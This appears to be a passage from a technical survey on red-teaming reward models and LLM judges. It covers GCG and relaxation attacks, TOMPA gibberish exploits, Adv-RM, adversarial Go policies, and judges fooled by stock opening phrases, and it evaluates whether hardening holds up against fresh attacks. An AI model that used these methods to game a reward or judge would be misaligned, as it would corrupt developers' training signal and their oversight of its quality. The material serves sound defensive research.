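Token replacement rarely produces text that a person or a language model would write. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) measured this on language models used as judges, using perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among at each position. The tokens that GCG found had perplexities between a million and a hundred million, while tokens sampled from a model's own predictions had perplexities between 1 and 100. The paper concludes that GCG is the stronger worst-case attack, but that sampled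 tokens are a more realistic guide to what a policy might learn to write. A perplexity filter would also catch most of what GCG finds, unless the tester adds a penalty for improbable text to the attack.

An attack can find a token sequence that can't occur in practice, because the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, would split the decoded text differently. The tester should therefore turn each result into text, tokenize it again, and count it only if it still scores highly.

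### Relaxing tokens to probabilities

Another way to use gradients on text is to replace each token with a set of probabilities over the whole vocabulary. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, give the model a weighted average of embeddings at each position,

$$e(\pi_i) = \sum_{j=1}^{V} \pi_{ij}\, e(j),$$

where $\pi_{ij}$ is the probability of token $j$ at position $i$ and $V$ the size of the vocabulary. Small changes in the probabilities cause small changes in the average, so gradient ascent works again. If one token has all the probability, the average is simply that token's embedding.

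The weakness is that the model may give an average a higher score than it would give any of the tokens in it. In the running example, putting 87.5% of the probability on the token at 0.2 and the rest on the token at 1 gives an average of exactly 0.3, where the gain peaks at 0.45. But text sampled from these probabilities gains 0.4 most of the time and loses 2.0 otherwise, so its average gain is only 0.1.

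To narrow this gap, Guo and colleagues don't feed in the probabilities directly. They draw a noisy version each time,

$$\tilde\pi_{ij} = \frac{\exp\big((\theta_{ij} + g_{ij})/T\big)}{\sum_{v=1}^{V}\exp\big((\theta_{iv} + g_{iv})/T\big)},$$

where $\theta$ holds the numbers being optimised, $g$ is random noise from a Gumbel distribution, and $T$ is a temperature. At a low temperature, almost all of the weight lands on one token in each draw, so the model mostly scores inputs close to real text. Tiwari and colleagues reach a similar result by adding a penalty on entropy, which measures how widely the probabilities are spread, and changing its strength during the search. Neither method guarantees that the final text works. Guo and colleagues point out that some samples may fail even after the optimisation has succeeded, so they draw several and test each.

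An advantage of relaxation is that the objective can include anything with a gradient. Adapted to a reward model, the objective of Guo and colleagues becomes

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{\tilde\pi}\big[\,r(x, e(\tilde\pi)) - \lambda_{1}\,\mathrm{NLL}(\tilde\pi) - \lambda_{2}\,\rho(y_{\text{bad}}, \tilde\pi)\,\big].$$

Here NLL is the negative log-likelihood of the text under a language model, which is high for text that doesn't read naturally. The function $\rho$ measures how far the meaning has moved from that of the starting response $y_{\text{bad}}$. The coefficients $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ weight these two penalties. The second penalty helps keep a bad response bad, but imperfectly, because adding a single "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning while changing little else.

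A related method, from *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (2023), also updates continuous vectors by gradient ascent, but computes each gradient at the embeddings of real tokens. At every step, the optimiser finds the token embedding nearest to each vector, takes the gradient there, and applies it to the continuous vector. Many updates may leave the nearest token unchanged, and when it does change, the score can jump in either direction.

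The last two methods, relaxation and nearest-token projection, never produced the target string in Zou and colleagues' comparison. But in Guo and colleagues' tests, relaxation cut a news classifier's accuracy from about 94% to 2.5%, while a leading earlier attack, which could query the classifier but not read its gradients, cut it to 10.6%. An optimiser's success on one kind of target is therefore a poor guide to its success on another, so a tester with access to the weights has good reason to run more than one optimiser.

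### Policy training from scores alone

The fourth method treats the reward model as a black box. The tester trains a language model to write high-scoring responses with the same kind of update that developers use in RLHF. For an attacking policy $\pi_\phi$, the gradient of the expected score is

$$\nabla_\phi\, \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y) - b)\,\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(y \mid x)\big],$$

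where $b$ is a baseline such as the average score of the sampled group. The gradient on the right belongs to the policy. The reward model contributes only a number, so the same method works against an ensemble, a score with a filter in front of it, or a model that the tester can reach only over the internet.

Policy training is also the closest of the four methods to how the reward model will be used. Its outputs are usually readable because the policy starts out writing fluent text. Once the tester has trained the policy, attacking a new prompt takes only one generation, whereas the gradient methods normally start a new search for each prompt.

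The main weakness of policy training as an attack is that it can reinforce only what the policy samples. If the policy would write some exploit once in a billion responses, a run of a million samples has a one in a thousand chance of producing it, and no update will make it more likely until then. The reward model's gradient with respect to its input can point towards an exploit that the policy has never sampled. If policy training finds no exploit, that is therefore good evidence that similar training runs won't find one, but weaker evidence that none exists.

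### Image generators, where the gradient reaches the weights

Text generators choose one token at a time, and these choices block the reward gradient just as swaps do. Many image generators produce numbers throughout. If $G_\theta(x)$ is the image that a generator with weights $\theta$ makes from prompt $x$, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta\, r\big(x, G_\theta(x)\big) = \left(\frac{\partial G_\theta(x)}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_{\text{image}}\, r.$$

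The reward model thus provides both a score for the whole image and a direction in which to change each pixel to raise that score. Developers use these directions to update the generator's weights as an ordinary training method, but doing so is also a white-box attack on the reward model.

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, trained a version of Stable Diffusion in this way. Stable Diffusion makes an image by starting from random noise and removing it in stages, and the team passed the gradient through only the last two to save memory. In one experiment they maximised only the score from CLIP, which measures how well an image matches its caption, and tracked three other reward models. After 200 steps the CLIP score had risen by 3.4%, and the scores from two models of human preference had barely changed. After 400 steps the CLIP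 score had risen by 7.3%, but the two preference scores had fallen by 2.8% and 4.4%.

This fits over-optimisation but isn't conclusive. CLIP agreed with human choices in only 60% of pairs, compared with 73% and 88% for the two models whose scores fell. However, the third model also agreed in 88% of pairs, and its score rose by 6.2%. Some of the conflict may therefore be a real trade-off between matching the prompt and looking good, as Ba and colleagues also recognise.

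Whether direct gradients make reward hacking more likely is an open question. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) mentions an earlier hypothesis that they do, but its experiments can't settle the question because they used reinforcement learning, which relies only on the scores. Distorted objects, duplicated limbs and similar artefacts still appeared under every reward tested, so hacking doesn't require direct gradients, even if they speed it up. The researchers also built about 200 pairs of images with and without such artefacts. Eight existing reward models scored the clean image higher between 39% and 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

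### How much the search space matters

*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, April 2026) shows that an optimiser that sees only the reward model's scores can find far worse errors when it searches beyond fluent text. In its attack, TOMPA, an ordinary language model writes a response, a fixed rule replaces every token with a different one, and the reward model scores the result. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write responses that score highly after the replacement. The language model doesn't have to write gibberish itself, because the rule turns even fluent sentences into gibberish.

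Zhang and colleagues tried two replacement rules. In the first, the attacking model and the reward model use different vocabularies, and each token is replaced by the one with the same number in the reward model's vocabulary. In the second, both models share a vocabulary, which is shuffled at random once before training. The team attacked two versions of Skywork-Reward-V2, one built on Llama and one on Qwen. The Llama version had ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark for reward models. They trained on 10,000 real user prompts and tested on 100 prompts from another collection, with eight responses to each. A response counted as a success if it scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

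| Responses | Llama version: mean score | Success rate | Qwen version: mean score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | 17.48 | – | 8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| TOMPA, different vocabularies | 33.64 | 97.6% | 16.86 | 97.9% |
| TOMPA, shuffled vocabulary | 43.78 | 100% | 14.81 | 92.9% |

The high scores came from the optimisation. The results for random tokens rule out the simplest alternative, that the reward models give high scores to any input unlike their training data. The replacement rule does not explain the scores either, because before any training, responses with a shuffled vocabulary averaged −18.15 on the Llama version and succeeded about 1% of the time. A developer who checked the Llama version on a fixed set of random strings would have found no failures in 800 attempts, but a fresh attack would have succeeded on every response.

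The random baseline had no successes in 800 attempts, which is compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.4%, so it doesn't show that high-scoring gibberish is extremely rare. Nor does it show which features of the text raise the score. Zhang and colleagues use printed samples rather than human ratings to support the claim that readers would see the text as gibberish. These samples mix several languages, fragments of code and repeated strings, and readers would almost certainly see them as gibberish.

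The attack by Zhang and colleagues succeeded with no drift penalty ($\beta = 0$). In an ordinary RLHF run, the penalty would probably keep the policy from producing such text. Suppose the starting model gives each token of a 2,048-token response a probability of 1 in 150 on average. A policy that always wrote this response would have a KL divergence of about 10,000 from the starting model. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty would be about 1,000 points, while the best attack scored only 26 points above the GPT-5 answers. The penalty would have to be about forty times weaker for the gain to exceed it.

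A shuffled vocabulary doesn't let the attacking model write any token sequence that it couldn't write before. Without the shuffle, though, the model would almost never have sampled such gibberish, so training would have had nothing to reinforce. The replacement rule changes where the search begins. In practice, policy training therefore searches only the text that the policy writes with appreciable probability at some point in training.

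Response length is also part of the search space. Zhang and colleagues truncated the responses from the first replacement rule and scored them again on the Llama version. At every length tested up to 1,792 tokens, the mean score was below that of the GPT-5 answers. It then jumped from about 7 at 1,792 tokens to more than 30 at the full 2,048. An evaluation that scored only the openings of these responses would have missed the exploit. These results don't rule out high-scoring short gibberish, because the attack was rewarded only for the score of the complete response.

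### What makes an attack fresh

Running an optimiser after the hardening is not sufficient for a fresh attack if the new run repeats the old one's choices.

A fresh attack needs new starting points as well as old exploits. Hardening lowers the scores of known exploits and probably of similar responses, so a search that begins at an old exploit may find only lower scores around it and stop. A starting point's initial score is a poor guide to how high a score the search will reach. On the Llama version, TOMPA's shuffled vocabulary started with a score well below that of random tokens and ended with the highest mean score of all. On the Qwen version, the other replacement rule did better. The attacking models differed too, so this isn't a clean comparison of starting points, but a tester who had run only one of the two attacks would have underestimated the errors of one of the reward models.

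The objective must also include the whole defence. Suppose developers replace a reward model with an ensemble of two and use the lower score. The reference answer gets 4 from both models. One bad response scores 9 and 1, and another scores 5 and 6. An attack on the first model alone would choose the response with 9 points, which the ensemble scores at 1, and the defence would look successful. An attack that maximises

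$$\min_k r_k(x,y)$$

would choose the other response, which beats the reference with a score of 5. In the same way, an attack on a model with an edited scoring layer has to use the edited weights, and an attack on a model behind a fluency filter needs a fluency term. If the defence includes a step without a useful gradient, such as a filter that only accepts or rejects, the tester can train a policy on the final score.

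Finally, the search space must allow exploits unlike the earlier ones. If the original attack only made responses longer, a new attack restricted to adding sentences would test whether the reward model still overrates length, but not whether it now overrates a confident tone or irrelevant citations. Only the developers' robustness claim should limit the search. If they claim robustness for fluent responses from a policy trained with a drift penalty, the tester should search for fluent responses under the same penalty, without restricting which of the reward model's flaws they exploit.

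## Rounds of adversarial training and re-attack

If a fresh attack on a hardened reward model succeeds, developers can retrain the model on the results and attack it again, repeating until an attack fails. Bukharin and colleagues turned this cycle into a training method called Adv-RM.

### The attack in Adv-RM

Adv-RM's attacking policy looks for responses that score high on the target reward model and very low on a second reward model. The second model's scores substitute for human ratings, which would cost too much to collect for every response. When the two scores differ this much, at least one is wrong, and the method assumes it is the target's.

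Rewarding any disagreement would not work well, because two models can agree that a response is good and differ only about how good it is. The attack therefore gives the second model's score much more weight:

$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y)=\begin{cases} r_1(x,y)-\lambda\, r_2(x,y) & \text{if } r_1(x,y)>T(x),\\ r_1(x,y)-C & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $r_1$ is the target's score and $r_2$ is the second model's, both rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The threshold $T(x)$ is the target's average score for the starting model's responses to the same prompt. Bukharin and colleagues tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for $\lambda$ and set the penalty $C$ to 25 points.

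Suppose $\lambda = 10$ and the threshold is 0. A response that the target scores at 1 and the second model at −2 earns 21 points. One that both models score at 2 earns −18, and one that the target scores at −0.5 earns −25.5. Above the threshold, lowering the second model's score by one point increases the reward as much as raising the target's score by ten. The attacking policy therefore learns to write responses that get a very low score from the second model and a slightly above-average score from the target.

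Both features of the formula were necessary. In one test, the full attack succeeded 92.91% of the time. Success fell to 16.41% when the two models were weighted equally. It fell to zero without the threshold, presumably because the policy can then earn reward for responses that both models score low.

The second model's low score is a useful sign of poor quality only when the disagreement is extreme. Bukharin and colleagues compared the weighted difference $r_1 - \lambda r_2$ with a gold reward model's score. The correlation was −0.05 for ordinary responses, so the difference was almost useless for judging their quality, but −0.70 for responses from the attacking policy. This is a reason to doubt ensembles that subtract a penalty for disagreement during policy training, since most of the disagreement they penalise may be noise.

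After the run, a filter keeps only responses that score above the threshold and have a weighted difference at least 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary responses. Without this filter, the success rate was 73.27%.

Bukharin and colleagues ran a synthetic test in which a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold reward. They used it to relabel a public preference dataset, trained two 8-billion-parameter reward models on the new labels, and attacked one with the help of the other. They counted an attack as a strict success when the target model scored the response above average but the gold model scored it more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. The attack had four attempts at each prompt, and they evaluated only the one with the largest weighted difference. It met the strict criterion on 92.91% of training prompts and 100% of test prompts.

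No other method exceeded 2.85%. Bukharin and colleagues reached that figure by simply training a policy on the target's score for three times as many steps as gave the best results. The policy's responses were often good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting. Two older attacks, which replace words with synonyms or rewrite a text in another style, never met the strict criterion.

### From attacks to a hardened model

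Those success rates are all for a conventionally trained reward model. To harden it, Bukharin and colleagues add about 1,000 of the successful attacks to the preference data, each as the rejected response in a new pair. The preferred response is one from the starting model that the target scored above average. Nobody has to label these pairs, because they assume the attack is the worse response. They then train a new reward model from scratch on the enlarged dataset, attack it in the same way, add the new successful attacks to the data and train again.

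After two rounds the attack no longer succeeded, and the team stopped. The success rate fell from round to round, as judged by the language model DeepSeek-R1, although such judges and human raters sometimes disagreed sharply about Adv-RM's attacks. Adding many more than 1,000 attacks to the training data made the final policy worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the reward model overfits when trained on too many attacks because they are too similar to one another.

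The benefits appeared mainly late in policy training. With real preference data, policies trained on the hardened model kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as those trained on a conventional one. In the synthetic test, peak policy quality rose only slightly. The reward model's score on RewardBench, a fixed benchmark of labelled pairs, rose from 83.29 to 83.99. On this benchmark alone, the two reward models would have looked nearly identical, although the hardened one withstood far more optimisation.

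Hardening the reward model tripled the computing time. Conventional training took 224 hours of computation on A100 chips, 32 for the reward model and 192 for the policy. Adv-RM took 672 hours, and the difference equals the time needed for two attacks and two new reward models. This implies that the total excludes a further attack on the finished model. That attack would add 192 hours, bringing the total to 864, so a developer short of computing time has an incentive to skip the most important test.

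### How fresh the last attack was

The last attack in Adv-RM was a new optimisation run against the new reward model, so it was much better evidence than a replay of earlier attacks. But it used the same algorithm as the attacks that had produced the training data and, like them, could find only text that a policy starting as an ordinary chat model can learn to write. Its failure shows that this attack had stopped working. The paper reports no other kind of attack on the hardened models.

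Relying on the second reward model narrows the search further. Suppose both models wrongly score a bad response at 3. With $\lambda = 10$ the response earns −27 points, less than the −25.5 for the failed attack in the example above. Training therefore steers the attacking policy away from shared errors. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the method may miss responses that all the reward models overrate. In the synthetic test the two models had the same base model and preference data and differed only in their random seeds, so they probably shared many errors. If developers also retrain the second model on the new pairs, the two will agree more often, and the attack may fail for that reason even if the target has as many exploits as before.

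The team stopped at the first failed attack, and that failure was also the main evidence that hardening had worked. With this rule, each extra round adds another chance for an unlucky attack to end the process. Suppose the hardening never works, but one attack in five fails anyway because the training run goes badly. Over five rounds, the chance that at least one attack fails is $1 - 0.8^5$, or 67%. After a failure, the team would stop and report a robust model. They could reduce this risk by attacking the final model several more times with different seeds, or with a different optimiser.

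The policy-training results are partly independent evidence. An ordinary policy maximises the target's score without consulting the second model, so it can exploit errors that both models share. These policies stayed stable for longer, which is a good sign for developers who plan to train in the same way. However, the recommended number of pairs and rounds also gave the best policies in these experiments, so the results may be somewhat better than those of a new training run.

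### Go programs that lost to new opponents

The fullest test of repeated hardening comes from the board game Go, where the rules decide who won, so researchers can measure success without a judge. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) introduced an adversary that beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, in 97% of games. The adversary gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then captures the whole ring, which KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe. Amateurs can easily beat this adversary, and one of the researchers learned to carry out the attack by hand.

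Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The first came from KataGo's developer, who since late 2022 had started a small share of the program's training games from positions typical of the attack. For the second, Tseng and colleagues alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the architecture.

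Every defence worked well against existing attacks. The original adversary never beat the program trained on special positions, and it won only 2.5% of its games against the transformer. The program from the ninth round beat all eight adversaries from the earlier rounds.

For the re-attack, the researchers trained new adversaries against frozen copies of the defended programs. An adversary could query the program's network on any position but not read its weights. The table gives the share of games that each new adversary won. The columns show the number of visits the defended program's search made before each move, a measure of how far it looks ahead.

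| Defended program | New adversary | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special positions, December 2023 | Non-cyclic "gift" attack | 91% | – | – |
| Special positions, December 2023 | Cyclic attack | – | 65% | 27% |
| Special positions, May 2024 | Cyclic attack | – | 75% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ninth adversary in the series | – | 59% | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Adversary from a separate run | 81% | 4% | – |
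| Vision transformer | Cyclic attack | – | – | 78% |

The May 2024 program had trained on positions from both attacks on its predecessor, but it still lost most of its games to another cyclic adversary. Training the adversaries against the first two defences took between 5% and 26% of the computation used to train their opponents. Most of the adversaries found variants of the original attack, with a larger ring or a different shape inside it. A human player can answer all of these variants in the same way, but the programs had learned to defend only against the ones they had trained on.

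Hardening made the programs harder to beat. The adversary from the separate run did well when the defended program searched little, but it won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits. The original adversary had won 97% against the undefended KataGo at that setting. However, the ninth adversary in the series won 59% of games against the same defended program at 4,096 visits. A tester who had seen only the 4% result would have thought the defence nearly complete. The nine rounds also weakened the program in general, since the undefended KataGo beat it in 66% of games when both searched equally.

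The series shows how a stopping rule like Adv-RM's can fail. In rounds five, six and eight, the new adversary did poorly against the program it had trained to beat, and a developer might have stopped after any of them and declared success. But the ninth adversary beat the programs from all three rounds, even when those programs searched extensively. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier adversaries had become stuck during training and that those programs were no more robust than the final one.

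The study is from 2024, and its percentages don't carry over to reward models. A policy trained under an ordinary drift penalty is also a weaker attacker than an adversary trained only to win. In other ways, though, Go should have been easier to defend, because the rules allow only a limited set of moves and the researchers already understood the attack they wanted to prevent.

### Best responses and exploitability

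Game theory has a name for what each new adversary tries to find. The best response to a strategy is the counter-strategy that gains the most against it. As before, let $M(y,r)$ be the number of undeserved points that an attack $y$ earns from a reward model $r$. The exploitability of $r$ is the gain of the best response minus the smallest such gain that developers could achieve with any reward model:

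$$\mathcal{E}(r) = \max_y M(y,r)\;-\;\min_{r'}\max_y M(y,r').$$

If the developers could train a reward model without exploits, the second term would be zero. Tseng and colleagues point out that an adversarial policy gives only a lower bound on exploitability.

Each round of adversarial training lowers $M(y,r)$ for the attacks found so far. But exploitability depends on the maximum over all attacks, and it can stay high in two ways even when the model withstands every attack it has just trained against.

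Repeated rounds of adversarial training can fail by alternating between two opposite errors. Suppose a reward model gives undeserved credit for length, and an attack gains one point by padding its answers. The developers retrain on these answers but overcorrect, and the new model gives one undeserved point for brevity. The next attack writes answers that are far too short, and retraining on those makes the model overrate length again. Each new model resists the previous attack, but the next attack still gains one point. Keeping the old attacks in the training data prevents this cycle, because the model must then score both long and short bad answers correctly.

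The other possibility is that the model has so many exploits that it can resist every past attack and still be almost as vulnerable to a new one. For example, a reward model might have 1,000 separate quirks, worth 2.000 points, 1.999 points and so on down to 1.001. In each round, an attack finds the largest and the developers remove it. After ten rounds, the model resists all ten known attacks, but the next attack still gains 1.990 points.

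The Go results resemble this second case. The programs had kept the data from all earlier rounds and still beat the old adversaries, so later training had not undone the earlier defences. New adversaries won because the training had not covered their variant of the attack.

A falling gain from fresh attacks would be better evidence of convergence, as long as the attacks don't become weaker. In the example with 1,000 quirks, the gain falls by only 0.001 points per round, so a tester would see that the process was far from finished. Tseng and colleagues suggest also measuring the least computation an attacker needs to train an adversary that wins a given share of games. Any successful attack gives an upper limit on that amount, since a more efficient attacker might need less.

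### Training both sides at once

Developers can update the attacker and the reward model in turn throughout training, instead of waiting for an attack to finish before retraining. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) applies this method to process reward models, which judge each step of a solution instead of the whole response. A generator takes a correct step in a maths solution and tries to rewrite it as a wrong one that the reward model will accept. The generator scores 1 if the reward model accepts the wrong step, 0 if the reward model catches the error, and −1 if the step is still correct. The reward model scores 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a mistake.

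The generator and the reward model take turns training, switching after every five updates. Half of the solution steps used to train the reward model are correct ones from reference solutions, and the other half come from the current generator and its past versions. Including the past versions guards against the kind of cycle described above. The generator's errors became subtler with training. In a probability problem about a die, it first miscounted the odd faces. Later it calculated every quantity correctly but took a plain average where the problem needed a weighted one.

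Juneja and colleagues prove that the game has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies at which neither side can gain by changing only its own, and give a proof that the training converges to it. The convergence proof relies on a penalty for drift and a bonus for randomness, which make each side's objective strongly concave in its own strategy, meaning that it curves downwards at or above some minimum rate. Strong concavity guarantees convergence only if the penalty is also large compared with the interaction between the players. Suppose one player chooses $x$ to maximise $-\tfrac{\tau}{2}x^2 + cxy$ and the other chooses $y$ to maximise $-\tfrac{\tau}{2}y^2 + cxy$. Both objectives are strongly concave, but gradient updates move away from the equilibrium at zero whenever $c > \tau$, because each player's move away from zero increases the other's incentive to do the same. The proof also concerns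 idealised strategies, and Juneja and colleagues say they do not claim to have found the equilibrium with real networks.

Even at the equilibrium, the drift penalty would restrain the generator's attack on the reward model. With a penalty of strength $\tau$ and no bonus for randomness, the generator's best strategy has the same form as in RLHF. It multiplies each step's original probability by $e^{V/\tau}$ and rescales, where $V$ is the step's expected payoff. For example, if $\tau = 0.1$, the starting model might write a certain error once in a billion attempts, and that error might always fool the reward model. If the reward model catches nearly everything else, the generator will write this error about once in 45,000 attempts. The reward model would then rarely be trained on this error, and a later attacker with a weaker penalty could use it far more often.

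The paper's main experiments test the finished reward model with ordinary optimisers, without training a new generator against it. In one, Juneja and colleagues used the reward model to train Gemma-3-12B, an open language model from Google, on maths problems. Accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark rose from 76.8% to 86.8%, compared with 80.0% for a reward based only on final answers, so the score remained useful while a policy optimised it. But final-answer accuracy doesn't show how many false steps the reward model accepted, since a solution can contain an error and still reach the right answer.

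Juneja and colleagues report that their reward model still accepted solutions that applied a theorem without meeting its conditions, such as using a convergence test for alternating series on a series whose terms don't alternate. They suspect that their generator could not produce errors of this kind. If so, the reward model has this weakness because the generator it trained against was limited, and a new attacker with a stronger generator might find many more examples.

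### Ordinary policy training as the re-attack

Developers can also run repeated rounds without a special attacker. In iterated RLHF, they train a policy on the reward model, collect new comparisons of that policy's responses, retrain the reward model and then train another policy. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied four such rounds with small language models. The reward models had 70 or 160 million parameters, the policy had 410 million, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model stood in for human annotators.

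Wolf and colleagues trained a new policy against every reward model in this study, including the last. The optimisation was strong because the drift penalty was only 0.0001 per unit of KL divergence, or 0.02 points at a divergence of 200. With the first reward model, the gold score, which measures true quality, collapsed beyond about that divergence and became negative. After four rounds, it stayed positive even at high divergence. The gains became small after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth in every version of the process the researchers tried.

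The remaining errors again lay far from the training data. Wolf and colleagues compared the full distribution of the reward model's scores with the gold model's, since averages can hide errors among the highest-scoring responses. The two distributions became more alike as the policy approached the kind of responses in the latest comparisons, then diverged again as it moved further away. This happened in all four rounds, most rapidly in the first. Collecting more comparisons kept the reward model reliable for longer during optimisation, but further optimisation could still lead the policy to responses that the reward model scored wrongly.

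Keeping the comparisons from all rounds worked best, probably more because it provided more data than because it preserved what the model had learned in earlier rounds. When Wolf and colleagues held the amount of data constant, a mixture from all rounds did only slightly better than the newest comparisons alone.

Training went best when each new policy started from the original model. A policy that continued from the previous round was often already over-optimised and could not recover, and its responses had become less varied. It would also be less useful for testing the reward model, because it would produce few new kinds of response.

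As a test of the final reward model, this set-up avoids two of Adv-RM's problems. Wolf and colleagues fixed the number of rounds instead of stopping when an attack failed, and they used the gold model to label the new comparisons, so they did not have to assume which responses were bad. But the optimiser was an ordinary PPO run that made no use of the reward model's known weaknesses. The results therefore show how the final model behaves under that kind of training, but not what an adaptive attacker could find.

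### Testing the reward model and policy together

A bad response does the most damage when the policy writes it and the reward model approves it. In *ARES*, Liang, Ma and colleagues search for such joint failures in a 1.7-billion-parameter chat model and a 4-billion-parameter reward model. Their attacker, another language model, writes a request that combines a harmful topic with a persona, a goal and a persuasive tactic. It also writes a harmful answer and a safe one. A language-model judge checks how the chat model responds to the request, and the reward model scores the two prepared answers.

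The system learns which combinations of ingredients to try, while the attacker's weights stay fixed. Each success raises the sampling weight of the ingredients involved by up to 40% and makes related ingredients more likely. After collecting 4,000 failures, Liang and colleagues retrain the reward model on those that fooled it, then train the chat model on the repaired reward. They repair the reward model first because the old one would keep rewarding some of the harmful answers.

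Liang and colleagues then ran a second round of attacks on the final, repaired system. The share of attempts that exposed a failure fell from 63.5% to 4.3%, which suggests that the repair worked well beyond the exact requests in the training data. But this figure combines failures of the chat model with those of the reward model. A chat model that refuses more requests could account for much of the decline even if the reward model still had many exploits. Liang and colleagues also don't explain whether the second search started afresh or kept the sampling weights from the first.

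Liang and colleagues report separate results for the repaired reward model only on RewardBench, where its accuracy on one set of harmful requests rose from 78.7% to 94.8%. That set is fixed, so it cannot replace a new attack on the reward model alone. The search covered only coherent requests built from the chosen ingredients, and they say the method is not meant to stop optimised strings such as those from GCG.

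The 4.3% is also an average over attempts, whereas an optimiser can keep trying and reinforce whatever works. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. Liang and colleagues describe many of the remaining failures as ambiguous cases, and argue that removing them all would make the chat model refuse too many harmless requests. It may be sensible to stop repairing a chat model at that point, but a policy in training could still learn to exploit any case where the reward model prefers the harmful answer.

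## Carry-over to other attacks and larger budgets

A reward model that withstands the kind of attack it was trained against, as in Adv-RM, may still be vulnerable to a different kind, or to the same kind with a larger budget.

### Judges hardened against known tricks

When training problems come with reference answers, developers often use a language model as a judge, which reads the question, the reference answer and the policy's response, and replies yes or no. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that collapsed with this setup. The policy stopped solving problems and wrote only short opening phrases, which the judge, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, kept accepting as correct.

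Zhao and colleagues listed ten such responses. Four contain no words, and the other six are stock phrases that announce a solution without giving one. One of the phrases fooled large open models in 60% to 90% of cases, and punctuation alone fooled GPT-4o in up to 35%.

To harden a judge, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini write 20,000 worked solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled these fragments as wrong answers. They added the fragments to 160,000 ordinary examples and trained two judges, both called Master-RM, on the combined data. None of the fragments matched a string on the list, yet the new judges almost never accepted the listed strings as correct answers. The larger judge did worse on one set of open-domain questions, where it accepted a punctuation mark 5.1% of the time.

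This is some evidence of generalisation, but the test strings and the training fragments are similar, since most in both sets are openings of solutions. *AdvJudge-Zero* reports a test of the smaller Master-RM with a much longer list of strings. The ten original strings fooled it on at most 0.02% of prompts in each of four datasets. The longer list fooled it on between 2.3% and 9.6%, counting a prompt if any string on the list worked. The new strings came from searches on other language models, so this test also used fixed attacks. Neither test ran an optimiser against Master-RM itself, so neither shows how well it would resist one.

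Even a fixed list of strings can produce different results in different papers. Zhao and colleagues report that one of their strings fooled Omni-Judge, a judge for maths answers, in 54.1% of cases on a multi-subject dataset. *AdvJudge-Zero* gives 0.34% for all ten strings together on the same judge and dataset. Different prompt templates or rules for selecting prompts might explain the gap.

### New searches against hardened judges

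The *AdvJudge-Zero* team also hardened three judges, and did attack them again. Its search uses a model's own next-token predictions to collect the 300 most likely single tokens, then 200 likely two-token strings, and so on down to five seven-token strings. It then submits each string as a complete response and checks whether the verdict changes from no to yes. On six general-purpose models, these strings fooled the judge on more than 90% of prompts in 22 of 24 combinations of model and dataset. These figures are a worst case, because the string replaces the whole response. When the team instead added strings to the end of a wrong solution, the rate was 58.1% for Omni-Judge and at most 27.5% for seven other judges.

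The team hardened Omni-Judge, a Llama-based judge, with strings found on Llama models. They then tested it with those strings and with strings found on other model families.

| Strings used to harden Omni-Judge | Fooled by strings from Llama models | Fooled by strings from other families |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 30.4% |
| 265, sampled at random | 0.0% | 32.3% |
| 265, with equal weight for nine types | 0.2% | 10.0% |
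| 10, spread over the types | 0.1% | 4.0% |
| 50, spread over the types | 0.7% | 99.9% |

All four hardened versions look nearly perfect against strings from Llama models, but against strings from other model families, one was no better than the original judge and another was far worse. *AdvJudge-Zero* attributes the worst result to the mix of strings, since most of the 40 extra ones belonged to two types. The versions with 10 and 50 strings were each trained only once, so some of the difference between them may be chance.

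For the re-attack, the team sampled new candidate strings from each hardened judge. None of 50 candidates fooled Omni-Judge, and none of 807 fooled Qwen3-30B. Qwen2.5-RLVR accepted 18 of 685, and 15 of those 18 contained a forged reference answer. The team classes forgery as a separate kind of attack, although a policy could learn to write such text too.

The result for Omni-Judge is weak evidence of robustness. Fifty failures are consistent with a success rate of up to about 6%, and this kind of search had worked poorly against Omni-Judge even before the hardening. It found only 35 strings that truly fooled the judge, each on a single prompt, because the text to which Omni-Judge assigns the highest probability is mostly attempts at the answer.

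In another test, the team repeated its search on two general-purpose models with a new random seed and obtained 3,954 new strings. This search did not target the hardened judges either. The hardened Qwen judges failed on 8.8% and 10.3% of prompts with the new strings, compared with about 0.5% when tested with strings from other families. Part of this rise is probably because the new list was about nine times as long as the old one, which gave the attack more chances on each prompt.

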